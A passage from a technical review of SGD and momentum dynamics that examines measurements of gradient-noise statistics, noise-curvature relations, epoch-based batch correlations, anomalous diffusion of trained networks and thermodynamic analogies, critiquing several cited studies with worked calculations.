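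| Comparison | Coefficient of \|∇L\|² | Coefficient of tr(C)/S |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD at η/(1 − β), against a smooth flow | η/(4(1 − β)) = 2.5η | η/(4(1 − β)) = 2.5η |
| Momentum, against a smooth flow (Ghosh and colleagues) | (1 + β)η/(4(1 − β)²) = 47.5η | η/(4(1 − β)) = 2.5η |
| Momentum, against steps without memory (Cattaneo and Shigida) | βη/(2(1 − β)²) = 45η | βη/(2(1 − β²)) = 2.4η |

The last two rows are consistent. The steps without memory also have finite size, so they have their own penalty, and adding it to the memory terms gives the coefficients of Ghosh and colleagues. For the gradient norm, the sum is 2.5η + 45η = 47.5η.

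Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the whole penalty is still about 1/(1 − β) times stronger than plain SGD's after adjusting the learning rate. For the noise part, this is because they count the factor 1/(1 − β) in the penalty even though it also multiplies the loss. Momentum and plain SGD have the same noise coefficient relative to the loss at equal effective learning rate, which agrees with the equivalence theorems.

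With label noise, adding the noise term to the covariance calculation would double the drift, because both describe the same effect. On the valley floor, tr(C) = σ² tr H, and the coefficient of Ghosh and colleagues gives ησ² tr H/(4(1 − β)S), exactly the valley penalty. If SGD draws its batches independently, the average velocity is −⟨∇L⟩/(1 − β), so the noise can bias the average movement only by spreading the parameters out, which the covariance calculation already fully includes. The modified loss of Ghosh and colleagues describes the path for one given sequence of batches. Averaging it at fixed parameters ignores the correlation between the current parameters and the batches that led there, and the averages of Cattaneo and Shigida have the same limitation.

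The gradient-norm term, the same correction that Lyu and colleagues derive, also has a limited range. At β = 0.9 it is 95ηh times the loss, so the expansion requires ηh well below 0.01. The next-order term in their expansion has an additional factor of about η/(1 − β)².

### Noise that avoids symmetry directions

Some valleys exist because of a symmetry, meaning a transformation of the parameters that leaves every prediction unchanged. The points that these transformations can reach from a given point form its orbit. No example's gradient has a component along an orbit, so batch noise acts only perpendicular to it.

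Menon, Stromme and Vacher (2026), in *On the implicit regularization of Langevin dynamics with projected noise*, study this with a diffusion that has noise of strength a across the orbits and b along them. They prove that at every time its distribution equals that of a diffusion with strength a in all directions and an extra drift

−(a² − b²) ∇ log(volume of the orbit).

If the noise is stronger across orbits than along them, the extra drift favours points with small orbits.

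Rotations about the origin illustrate the reason. Their orbits are spheres, and a small random step tangent to a sphere always ends slightly further from the centre. Isotropic noise in d dimensions includes such steps, so it pushes outwards. Removing them has the same effect on the distribution as adding an inward drift, which equals (d − 1)/r at distance r when a = 1 and b = 0.

The theorem applies only to symmetries that preserve distances, such as rotations, and the initial distribution must share the symmetry. It therefore excludes the rescaling symmetry of networks with rectified linear units. The model also has no momentum, and its noise stays equally strong at the minimum, whereas batch noise vanishes there if the network fits its data exactly.

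In *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) start from the decay of u² − w² in the product model, which has a rescaling symmetry. They then construct a model in which each weight is a cubic polynomial of two parameters, chosen so that noisy training favours weights of −1 and +1. In a test on recovering binary interactions between spins, this model performed about as well as one with a tuned explicit penalty.

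## Measurements of gradient noise against the model's assumptions

The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model assumes that the gradient noise is Gaussian, constant near the minimum and independent from batch to batch. Its simplest results also require the noise covariance to be proportional to the Hessian. None of these assumptions holds exactly in trained networks, but several of the model's results hold under weaker ones.

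### Gaussian noise

The formulas for Σ use only the mean and covariance of the noise, so they hold for any noise with finite variance. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the variance of gradient noise is infinite. They modelled the noise with stable distributions, which have a tail index ν of at most 2. At ν = 2 the distribution is Gaussian. At lower values its tails fall off like 1/|x|^(1+ν) and its variance is infinite.

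They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on standard image datasets with plain SGD. Every 100 steps they computed the noise of each batch, pooled the components of all the noise vectors, and estimated a single ν from them. On CIFAR-10 the estimates were 1.1 to 1.2 for fully connected networks and 1.0 to 1.1 for convolutional networks wide enough to perform well. Larger batches hardly changed the estimates. Noise of this kind makes the parameters jump, so the time SGD takes to leave a basin would depend on the basin's width, not on the height of the barrier.

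The estimator adds up the numbers in blocks of K and compares the typical size of a block's sum with that of a single number. Sums of K independent draws from a stable distribution grow like K^(1/ν), which is √K for a Gaussian. Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, object that the method assumes the noise follows a stable distribution, and that the components of a gradient are neither independent nor identically distributed. Unequal scales alone can produce the reported values. For blocks of 100 independent Gaussian numbers, one with standard deviation 1 and 99 with standard deviation 0.01, the estimator returns ν ≈ 1.01 rather than the Gaussian value of 2.

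Panigrahi and colleagues instead drew 1,000 independent batches at fixed parameters, projected the noise onto 1,000 random directions and applied standard tests of Gaussianity. For a ResNet-18, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training with batches of 4,096, only early in training with batches of 256, and never with batches of 32. Non-Gaussian stable noise cannot explain the result at 32, because averaging preserves its index. A batch of 4,096 is an average of 128 batches of 32, so its noise would also be non-Gaussian. The tests could miss noise that is clearly non-Gaussian along a particular eigenvector of the Hessian, because a random direction mixes all the components, which pushes the distribution towards a Gaussian.

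*On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reconciled much of the evidence by distinguishing how the components of a single batch gradient vary across parameters from how one component varies across batches. Only the variation across batches concerns the noise in the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model. For a trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100, a power law fitted the components of 69% of the batch gradients. A power law fitted the variation across batches for none of the parameters, while 57% of them passed a test for Gaussian noise. The heavy tails therefore come mostly from parameters having gradients of very different sizes.

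The other 43% of parameters failed the Gaussian test, and the pass rate stayed well below 95% even with batches of 1,000. Pass rates depend on how many batches the test uses, since a larger sample exposes smaller deviations. In *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021), with batches of 2,048, over 60% of a network's noise passed when the test used 200 batches and over 50% when it used 600. With a finite dataset, the batch gradient at a given θ takes finitely many values, so its variance is finite and a power law can describe it only over a limited range.

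Moderate deviations from Gaussian noise matter little near a quadratic minimum, because θ is a weighted sum of the noise from many past steps. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for heavier tails, is one measure of these deviations. For plain SGD, the excess kurtosis of θ is (1 − r²)/(1 + r²) times that of the noise, with r = 1 − ηh. At ηh = 0.01, this factor is about 1%. The covariance formulas still hold, and the distribution of θ stays close to Gaussian in flat directions. In steep directions, θ depends mainly on the last few batches, so the Gaussian approximation is less reliable.

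### Momentum with heavy-tailed noise

Suppose nonetheless that the noise along one direction is stable, with index ν and scale s, a measure of width that remains finite when the variance does not. Near a quadratic minimum the heavy-ball update is linear, and a weighted sum of independent stable draws is stable with the same index. Under strong friction, a kick moves θ by the effective learning rate α = η/(1 − β) times itself, and the displacement then shrinks by a factor e^(−αh) per step. Adding up the ν-th powers of these displacements gives

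(scale of θ)^ν ≈ s^ν α^(ν−1)/(νh).

At ν = 2 this is the usual Gaussian result. Below 2, η and β still act only through the effective learning rate, but the average excess loss is infinite and the temperature has no meaning. The learning rate also affects the spread less. At ν = 1.1, cutting α tenfold narrows the distribution by a factor of 1.2, compared with 3.2 for Gaussian noise.

If the loss is not quadratic, heavy-tailed noise also destroys the Gibbs form, and the stationary density can peak away from the minima. Fractional underdamped Langevin dynamics, which Şimşekli and co-workers proposed in 2020, restores the Gibbs form by changing how the position follows the velocity. Let φ(v) be the stable density that friction and noise alone would give the velocity. The position moves at the rate −∇log φ(v) instead of v. The two terms containing ∇L in the equation for the density then cancel,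 and exp(−L(θ))φ(v) is stationary.

For a Gaussian φ, the new rate is proportional to v, as in the ordinary model. At ν = 1 it is 2v/(k² + v²), where k is the scale of the velocity. This rate falls towards zero as v becomes very large, so a huge kick to the velocity barely moves the parameters. Gradient clipping, which caps the length of each gradient, has a similar effect. The construction describes a modified algorithm, so it does not establish a Gibbs distribution for heavy-ball SGD.

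Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, analyse heavy-tailed SGD without momentum and with clipped steps. The time to escape a basin grows roughly like η^(−J(ν−1)−1), where J is the smallest number of maximum-length jumps that can carry the parameters out. At ν = 1.5 and η = 0.01, leaving out constants, escape takes 1,000 steps for J = 1 and 10,000 for J = 2. As η falls, SGD spends almost all its time in the basins with the largest J. Without clipping, escape takes about η^(−ν) steps from every basin, with a prefactor that depends on the basin's width. With Gaussian noise, it takes exponentially long. In their network experiments, Wang and Rhee add the heavy tails themselves before clipping, so the flatter minima they find support their method but are not evidence that ordinary batch noise is heavy-tailed.

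### Noise proportional to the Hessian

The usual argument for C = H goes through the Fisher information. For a model that gives label y the probability p, the cross-entropy loss of an example is ℓ = −log p, and differentiating twice gives

∇²ℓ = ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ − ∇²p/p.

Averaged over the training data, the left side is H. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero, so the first term on the right averages to C. If the labels occur with exactly the probabilities the model assigns, the last term averages to the sum of ∇²p over all labels. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add to 1, so C = H.

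Linear regression with label noise of variance σ² meets the corresponding condition at the true parameters, where C = σ²H. SGD does not stay exactly there. For Gaussian inputs, Ziyin and colleagues find that the noise covariance averaged over the stationary distribution is

C = σ²H + tr(HΣ)H + HΣH.

For small steps, the middle term is τ tr(H) times the first, and the last term is τh times the first along a direction of curvature h. With τ = 0.0039 and tr(H) = 10, the middle term adds 4%, so proportionality holds well.

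Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) explain in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that classification is different. Each training example has one fixed label, so to match the data the model would have to give every correct label probability 1. A network with a softmax output reaches that only with infinite weights, where the noise vanishes. They also argue from units that any constant of proportionality between the noise covariance C and the Hessian H must scale with the loss, because multiplying the loss by ten multiplies H by ten but C by a hundred.

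Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, computed C and H for one fully connected layer of about 2,500 weights, and compared the noise variance with the curvature along at least several hundred of the steepest eigenvectors. The variance followed a power law in the curvature, Cᵢᵢ ∝ hᵢ^γ. The table gives the fitted γ for ten classes, and its last column shows what γ implies for the stationary variance τCᵢᵢ/hᵢ, which is proportional to hᵢ^(γ−1).

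| Data and network | γ, squared error | γ, cross-entropy | Parameter variance at curvature 100h relative to h, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.98 | 1.31 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.00 | 1.51 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.4 |

The prediction of equal spread in every curved direction still holds under squared error, but under cross-entropy it can be off by a factor of ten in variance, with more spread in the steep directions. The power-law exponents apply to individual layers. They decreased towards the output in a network with four hidden weight matrices, and all the layers together need not follow a single power law.

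Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Hessians of single examples. H is their average, while C is roughly proportional to the average of their squares, which gives more weight to examples with high curvature. Under cross-entropy, an example's highest curvature tends to be larger when its direction is closer to the steep directions of H. When they replaced each example's highest curvature with the mean over examples, γ fell towards 1 for cross-entropy and hardly changed for squared error.

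They also checked whether C and H share principal directions, as the simple formula for momentum requires. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the correlation between the noise along two different eigenvectors of H averaged 0.066 in magnitude, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of C. The largest remaining off-diagonal entries link the few steepest directions to the others. Momentum matters most for these pairs, because the term missing from Mandt and colleagues' formula grows with (hᵢ − hⱼ)². The commutator of C and H gives these entries the most weight, and in some cases it was no smaller than for a randomly rotated C.

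Xie, Tang and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalues of C and H sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, but that in trained networks the two spectra fell off at similar rates. These results are stronger evidence against C = H than against C ∝ H. The largest eigenvalues of the batch noise shrank in inverse proportion to the batch size, as the model assumes. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* reported a high cosine similarity between C and H in several image-recognition networks. The largest entries dominate that measure, so it can be high even when γ is well above 1.

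The formulas τCᵢᵢ/hᵢ for the variances and ½τ tr(C) for the excess loss do not require C to be proportional to H, but the penalty on tr(H) along a valley does. If C equalled a fixed constant times H^γ along the whole valley floor, the drift formula would instead give a penalty on the sum of the hᵢ^γ, which weighs steep directions more heavily when γ > 1.

### Noise that depends on position

A network that fits every example exactly has no gradient noise at that point. Ziyin and colleagues extend this to minima with a small positive loss. For squared error, when the examples have similar losses,

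C ≈ 2L·H,

so the training loss L sets the constant of proportionality, with 2L in place of σ². Noise falls as training fits the data better, and two minima with the same Hessian can have very different noise. This affects the escape formula of Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, which assumes C = H and so predicts fast escape from any sharp minimum. As Ziyin and colleagues note, SGD cannot leave a minimum with zero loss, however sharp it is.

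Weight decay prevents an exact fit, so the gradient noise does not vanish. At the regularised minimum, the average gradient of the data loss is −λθ instead of zero, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. The noise covariance therefore becomes 2L·H − λ²θθᵀ, where L is the data loss and H is its Hessian.

Noise also grows with distance from the minimum, because the curvature differs between batches, as *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) sets out. In the one-parameter regression treated earlier in discrete time, let θ be the distance from the true parameter and ρ again the relative variance of the single-example curvature. The variance of a single-example gradient is then

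c(θ) = σ²h + ρh²θ².

Putting c(θ) into the diffusion model of plain SGD and setting the probability current to zero gives

p(θ) ∝ (σ² + ρhθ²)^(−(1+ν)/2),  with ν = 1 + 2S/(ρηh).

This is a Student's t-distribution. Near the centre it looks like the Gaussian of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model, with variance close to τσ², but its tails fall off as a power law with index ν. These tails can arise even if no batch has heavy-tailed noise. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηh_B, where h_B is the curvature of the batch, and a run of batches with |1 − ηh_B| > 1 can carry θ far from the centre. In discrete time, the exact index is the value of ν at which the average of |1 − ηh_B|^ν equals 1. Setting ν = 2 recovers the stability limit found earlier for this regression.

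With Gaussian inputs and one example per batch, the exact tail index is just under 3 at ηh = 0.5 and about 17 at ηh = 0.1. The diffusion formula gives 3 and 11, and the discrete-time estimate of Ziyin and colleagues gives 3 and 19. With S = 32 and ηh = 0.1, the diffusion formula gives 321, and the distribution could not be distinguished from a Gaussian in any realistic run. Under strong friction, the effective learning rate takes the place of η, so momentum makes the tails heavier at fixed η.

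According to *Power-law Dynamic arising from machine learning* (2023), a model with position-dependent noise matches SGD better than one with constant noise. The constant-noise formula still approximates the variance near a minimum well when there is label noise and batch sizes are ordinary. It fails for rare large excursions, and fails completely without label noise (σ = 0), where SGD comes to rest at the minimum.

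### Batches drawn without replacement

Most training code shuffles the data and goes through all of it once per epoch. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, work out what this does to momentum SGD. (The work also circulates under the title *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*.)

With M = N/S batches per epoch and fixed parameters, the M batch gradients average exactly to the full gradient, so their noises sum to zero. If each has variance c/S, any two in the same epoch must have covariance −c/(S(M − 1)). Two batches j steps apart belong to the same epoch with probability (M − j)/M, which gives a correlation of

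−(M − j)/(M(M − 1)).

Each correlation is only about −0.001 when M = 1,000, but together they cancel the variance of a single batch, so noise does not accumulate from one epoch to the next.

Steep directions do not feel this, because the restoring force erases a kick long before the epoch ends. A flat direction remembers whole epochs. Within an epoch, its noise behaves like a random walk that must return to its starting point. After t steps such a walk has variance t(M − t)/M times that of one step, which averages to about M/6 over the epoch. Multiplying by the square of the effective learning rate gives the variance of the parameter:

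α²cM/(6S).

Unlike τc/h, this does not grow without limit as h goes to zero. The two expressions are equal at the curvature

h = 3(1 − β)/(ηM) = 3/(αM).

The formulas for independent noise hold above the crossover curvature, and below it the variance is smaller than they predict. Momentum shifts the crossover only through the effective learning rate, if an epoch is much longer than the 1/(1 − β) steps over which momentum averages. For η = 0.1, β = 0.9 and 390 batches per epoch, the crossover is at h ≈ 0.008.

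Kühn and Rosenow tested this on a LeNet with about 137,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.9 and batches of 50. After 100 epochs, they held the learning rate at 0.0007 for 20 more and measured the variance along the 5,000 steepest eigenvectors of H. With these settings, the crossover is at h ≈ 0.43. The measured noise correlations closely matched the formula, which also suggests that the noise changed little with position during these epochs. In the flat regime, theory with C ∝ H predicts a variance proportional to the curvature, which means an exponent of 1, and the fitted exponent was 1.08.

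The parameters were still drifting during the measurement, so Kühn and Rosenow subtracted the average velocity before computing variances. Memory in the flattest directions lasts about 6,300 steps, or six epochs, which is a sizeable part of the 20 epochs they recorded. The short window and the subtraction could each lower the measured variance in flat directions. However, runs that drew batches with replacement behaved quite differently, which suggests that sampling without replacement is the main cause of the low variance.

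Treating gradient noise as independent between steps is therefore safe for steep directions but not for flat ones, where the equal spread predicted under C = σ²H fails. In the LeNet, the predicted excess loss from the 5,000 directions was 62% lower than with equal spread, because many of them are flat. By the drift formula, flat directions across a valley should also contribute less to the movement along it when the noise comes from shuffled batches. Label noise drawn afresh at every step does not cancel over an epoch, so the results for it do not change.

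## Trained networks left running: diffusion, isotropy and entropy

The noise measurements test the assumptions of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model. Researchers can also test its predictions about the long-run motion of the parameters by continuing to train a network at a constant learning rate after its accuracy has stopped improving, and recording where the parameters go.

### Ten more epochs on ImageNet

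Kunin and colleagues took five convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, and trained them for ten more epochs. Three were VGGs and two were ResNets, both standard architectures for recognising images. The additional training used β = 0.9, batches of 256, weight decay and the low learning rates from the end of the original training, 10⁻⁵ for the VGGs and 10⁻⁴ for the ResNets. Each run took about 5,000 steps per epoch, or 50,000 in total.

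The squared length of a single step stayed nearly constant in all five networks. The squared distance from the starting point kept growing, roughly as kᶜ after k steps. Brownian motion has c = 1. Diffusion with any other exponent is called anomalous, and it is superdiffusion if c > 1 and subdiffusion if c < 1.

### One fitted constant

The stationary distribution predicts the average squared step length:

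η²σ² tr(H) / (S(1 − β²)).

For a large network, σ² is unknown and tr(H) takes too much computation, so Kunin and colleagues measured the step length of the ResNet-18 at η = 10⁻⁴, S = 256 and β = 0.9, and solved for the product σ² tr(H). They used this single number to predict the step length at other settings, varying one hyperparameter at a time over two-epoch runs: η from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, S from 32 to 1,024 and β from 0.8 to 0.99. The predictions matched the measurements, even though the formula's factor for η alone changes 10,000-fold over this range.

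The match doesn't require the network to stay in one quadratic basin, though they take it as strong evidence that it does. If noise dominates the gradients, the average squared step is η² tr(C)/(S(1 − β²)) on any loss surface, even a flat one, because the velocity is a weighted sum of past noise. The Hessian appears in their formula only because the model assumes C = σ²H.

The fitted constant is evidence that tr(C) hardly changes across these settings and that the steps are almost entirely noise. A steady average gradient g would add η²|g|²/(1 − β)² to the squared step. That term would not shrink as the batch size increases, and it would grow 400-fold between β = 0.8 and β = 0.99, while the noise term grows 18-fold.

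A constant speed is also weak evidence of stationarity. The velocity depends mainly on the last 1/(1 − β) or so gradients (10 at β = 0.9), so it settles almost immediately, even if the parameters are far from stationary.

### Isotropy and rotation

If C = σ²H, the parameters should spread equally in all curved directions. Kunin and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 trained for five more epochs. They estimated the 30 steepest eigenvectors of the Hessian from 40,000 images and projected the path onto the steepest and the thirtieth, whose curvatures differ about sixfold. If the noise were equally strong in both directions, the path would be about √6 ≈ 2.4 times as wide along the flatter one. Instead, the path spread about equally along both, although training and test loss both rose much faster along the steeper one. The velocities spread more widely in the steeper direction, as expected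 if the noise is stronger there.

The comparison is visual and covers two directions out of millions, both among the 30 steepest. It agrees with the gradient noise measurements, in which variance rises roughly in step with curvature among steep directions, but it doesn't cover the flat ones.

Plotting position against velocity along each eigenvector gave noisy clockwise loops. Any bounded motion, such as a pendulum's, circles clockwise in such a plot, so the direction is not evidence for the model. The rate of rotation could test the model, which predicts frequencies in the ratio √6 for this pair. A Fourier analysis confirmed that the dominant frequencies differ, but Kunin and colleagues do not report their ratio.

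Their sharper test of the drift uses a linear model trained on CIFAR-10, where the loss really is quadratic. With η = 10⁻⁵, batches of 512 and β of 0.9 or 0.99, the predicted average path along the steepest eigenvector, including its oscillations, matched the measured path almost perfectly. This confirms how the parameters approach the minimum but does not test how they are distributed once they get there.

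### Relaxation times at these settings

A run can show the stationary distribution along a direction only if it lasts much longer than the relaxation time along that direction. For an overdamped direction with curvature h, the relaxation time is about (1 − β)/(ηh) steps, or 1,000/h at η = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.9. At these settings, directions with curvature below about 26 are overdamped.

Suppose that the parameters start in the stationary state, that the noise is independent from step to step, and that an observer computes the variance around the run's own average. If the relaxation time is x times the length of the run, the observer sees on average a fraction

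1 − 2x + 2x²(1 − e^(−1/x))

of the true stationary variance.

| Curvature h | Relaxation time, steps | Relaxation time, epochs | Variance seen in 5 epochs | Variance seen in 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2 | 49% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 20 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Ten epochs are enough for the parameters to relax along steep directions but far too few along flat ones, and a trained network has many flat directions. Where the curvature is zero, only weight decay pulls the parameters back. With the ResNets' weight-decay coefficient of 10⁻⁴, this relaxation takes about 10 million steps, or 2,000 epochs. Every relaxation time in the table is ten times longer for the VGGs because their learning rate is ten times lower.

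Even in steep directions, a single run gives only a rough estimate of the variance. Over n steps, the typical relative error is about √(2T/n), where T is the relaxation time. For h = 1 over five epochs, the error is 28%, which is small enough to distinguish equal spread from a sixfold difference but too large to detect a 20 or 30% departure from equal spread.

### Spurious patterns from a single path

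For runs much shorter than the relaxation time, the fraction in the table is approximately 1/(3x), which is proportional to the curvature h. The variance measured in a short run is therefore approximately proportional to h in flat directions, even if the stationary variance is the same in all of them.

In an earlier study, Feng and Tu found that the parameters of several image-recognition networks varied more in directions of higher curvature. They identified the directions by principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of points varies most. According to Kühn and Rosenow, the finite length of the parameters' path causes significant artefacts in this method.

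A random walk shows how large such artefacts can be. If the noise is equally strong in a very large number of directions and nothing pulls the parameters back, principal component analysis of one finite path puts about 61% of the variance on the first component and 15% on the second, and the share of the k-th falls as 1/k². The process has none of this structure, and the leading components are the directions in which this particular path happened to travel furthest.

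Kühn and Rosenow avoided the problem by projecting the path onto eigenvectors of the Hessian, which do not depend on the path. However, a short observation window also produces the proportionality to h that they predict for shuffled batches, so their case depends on the control runs that sampled batches with replacement rather than on the exponent.

They also define the stationary covariance as an average over one infinitely long run, not over many runs stopped at the same step. The two averages agree only if every run can reach the same regions. If the network's loss has many valleys, separate runs may end in different ones, and averaging over them would then mix the spread within each valley with the distance between valleys.

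### Distance that keeps growing

A growing distance does not rule out a stationary state in the steep directions. Along an overdamped direction with stationary variance q and relaxation time T, the average squared distance travelled in t steps from a stationary start is about

2q(1 − e^(−t/T)).

The mean squared displacement along a single direction grows linearly at first and then levels off at 2q, where q is the stationary variance. Steep directions level off within the run while flat ones are still growing, so the total keeps growing. With a broad range of curvatures, the total can look like a power law. If q is the same in every direction and the number of directions per unit of curvature h is proportional to h^(−s), with s between 1 and 2, the total grows as t^(s−1). A spectrum with s = 1.8 would give an exponent of c = 0.8, even though each direction follows an ordinary Ornstein-Uhlenbeck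 process.

Overdamped directions cannot produce a diffusion exponent much above 1 over thousands of steps. Kunin and colleagues attribute superdiffusion to these directions, where they expect velocities to stay positively correlated for a long time. But by their own formula, the correlation turns negative after about ((1 + β)/(1 − β)) ln(2ζ) steps, where ζ is the damping ratio, and stays negative. For h = 0.01 at the default settings, this takes about 90 steps. The correlation must turn negative because the restoring force eventually undoes each excursion. Beyond the first hundred steps or so, each such direction therefore diffuses at most about linearly.

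An exponent clearly above 1 needs another source. The most likely is net movement in a consistent direction, which adds a term proportional to t². The network could be drifting slowly along a valley, or returning from a starting point that was not typical of the stationary state. This agrees well with their observation that the fitted exponent rose, by diminishing amounts, as they fitted longer stretches of the ResNet-18's path. They suggest a sum of power laws in which the leading term gradually dominates, and diffusion plus drift has this form. In a stationary state, the exponent should instead fall with time, because more directions reach their ceiling.

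Shuffled batches make noise an even less likely cause. For η = 10⁻⁴, β = 0.9 and 5,000 batches per epoch, Kühn and Rosenow's formula gives a crossover curvature of about 0.6, below which the noise cancels over each epoch instead of accumulating. If the runs used shuffled epochs, as most training code does, a lasting random walk in flat directions would need either fresh randomness, such as random cropping of the images, or gradients that change as the parameters move.

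#### How the exponent depends on the settings

In the same two-epoch runs, raising the learning rate or the momentum lowered the exponent. Kunin and colleagues attribute this to underdamped oscillations and conclude that a larger learning rate slows movement through parameter space. But a lower exponent does not imply a shorter distance. With independent noise, the model's expected distance at any given time increases with η, because both the ceiling and the rate of approach increase. The exponent can fall without oscillation if more directions reach their ceiling within the run.

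The batch size had a non-monotonic effect, although the damping ratio does not depend on it. A possible reason is that the sweep also changed the length of the path, which affects the fitted exponent. Two epochs contain about 80,000 steps at S = 32 but only 2,500 at S = 1,024.

Other studies have found different growth laws. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites Hu and co-workers for ordinary diffusion and Hoffer and co-workers for much slower, logarithmic growth. Hoffer and co-workers measured the distance from an untrained network at the beginning of training, so their result concerns an earlier phase.

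A better test of stationarity is to vary when the measurement starts, because in a stationary state the average distance between two points on the path depends only on the time between them. Chen, Qu and Gong (2020), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, varied the starting time and found that the exponent changed: superdiffusion dominated early in training and gave way to subdiffusion. After about 500 epochs, or 24,000 steps, the behaviour stopped changing. A partly relaxed Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process would show subdiffusion, but an unchanging exponent is necessary for stationarity, not sufficient.

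### Loss against entropy

Another approach describes the whole distribution by its entropy, which measures how widely the parameters spread. In physics, a system at fixed temperature and volume settles into the state with the lowest free energy, which is the average energy minus temperature times entropy. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, test whether SGD does the same, with the training loss as the energy and a temperature that rises with the learning rate.

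Their experiments use SGD without momentum. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with independently drawn batches of 128 and 28 learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 1. Normalisation made the networks scale-invariant, so multiplying all the trained weights by a constant leaves the predictions unchanged. After every step they rescaled the weights to length 1, so the weights' length could not affect how fast their direction changed.

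#### Estimating the entropy

Measuring the average loss is easy. A reliable estimate of entropy in D dimensions would need a number of samples that grows exponentially with D. Sadrtdinov and colleagues used a substitute. They took windows of 1,000 points from a run, joined each point to its 50 nearest neighbours, and computed

D log(total length of the links) − (D − 1) log(1,000),

which equals the entropy up to a constant if there are enough samples. They assume that it at least rises and falls with the true entropy.

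A window of 1,000 points spans at most 999 dimensions, and these networks have many thousands. The points also come from one path, and in a high-dimensional random walk the nearest points are mostly those visited just before and after. The estimate may therefore reflect how fast SGD moves more than how widely it eventually spreads. Flat directions are the most prone to this error because the spread takes longest to develop there.

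#### What the temperature test shows

For each learning rate, they looked for a temperature at which that run had a lower free energy than the runs at all the other learning rates. This amounts to setting

temperature = (change in average loss) / (change in entropy)

between neighbouring learning rates. For networks too small to fit all the training data, such a temperature existed over a wide range and rose steadily with the learning rate. For the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the range was 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². They left out lower rates, at which training had not settled, and higher ones, at which SGD came close to wandering at random over the sphere. They also smoothed the loss and entropy curves first.

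The test compares SGD only with SGD at other learning rates, not with every possible distribution. It succeeds whenever the average loss is a convex, increasing function of the entropy across the runs. That is a real property of the data but a weak one, because the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model has it for any shape of noise. In D dimensions the model's excess loss is ½τ tr(C), and for plain SGD its entropy is (D/2) log τ plus a constant. Dividing the change in one by the change in the other gives a temperature of

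τ tr(C)/D,

which is proportional to the learning rate even if the stationary distribution is not the Gibbs distribution of the training loss. A well-behaved temperature is therefore consistent with the Gibbs form but cannot establish it.

#### Where the description fails

Networks large enough to fit every training example behaved the same way only at moderate learning rates. For the wider convolutional network on CIFAR-10, 11 of the 28 rates were usable, from 10⁻³ to 5.2 × 10⁻³. At lower rates, the loss and entropy never stopped falling. Sadrtdinov and colleagues then estimated the temperature from changes during training instead of between runs, and it decayed towards zero.

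This happens because batch noise vanishes at an exact fit. They illustrate this with a loss on a sphere, where each example has zero loss on its own great circle. Two great circles always cross, so with two examples SGD settles exactly at a crossing. Three generally have no common point, so with three examples SGD keeps fluctuating near the point that best fits all three.

A real network fell between these cases. Near an exact fit, the typical length of a single batch's gradient should be proportional to the length of the full gradient. In the wide network trained on all 50,000 images, it shrank only as the full gradient's length to the power 0.78. With smaller training sets, the exponent was closer to 1. The noise was therefore shrinking more slowly than the full gradient, and the runs were too short to show whether it would eventually vanish.

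### Scale-invariant networks as an ideal gas

The companion study *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weight decay and lets the length r of the weight vector vary. In its analogy with a gas, r corresponds to volume and weight decay to pressure. Its experiments also use plain SGD, and it leaves extending the theory to momentum for future work.

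The law comes from a simple balance. In a scale-invariant network, every gradient is perpendicular to the weights, because changing their length does not change the loss. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step therefore makes the weight vector longer. With d parameters and noise variance σ² per parameter at length 1 (here σ² belongs to the batch gradient), the noise adds η²σ²(d − 1)/r² to r² at each step, and weight decay removes 2ηλr². At balance,

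λ · r²/2 = ((d − 1)/2) · (η/r²) · σ²/2.

This has the form of the ideal gas law, pV = RT, with pressure p = λ, volume V = r²/2, gas constant R = (d − 1)/2 and temperature T = (η/r²)σ²/2. The ratio η/r² sets how fast the weights change direction. In the literature on scale invariance, "effective learning rate" means this ratio, not η/(1 − β).

The measured lengths followed this law closely except at large η and λ. The continuous-time equation leaves out the squared length of the full gradient, and adding this term to the noise removed most of the deviations. The noise variance changed with the product ηλ, although it is constant in the theory. At strong weight decay, this made the temperature fall as η rose over part of its range.

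#### The entropy relation

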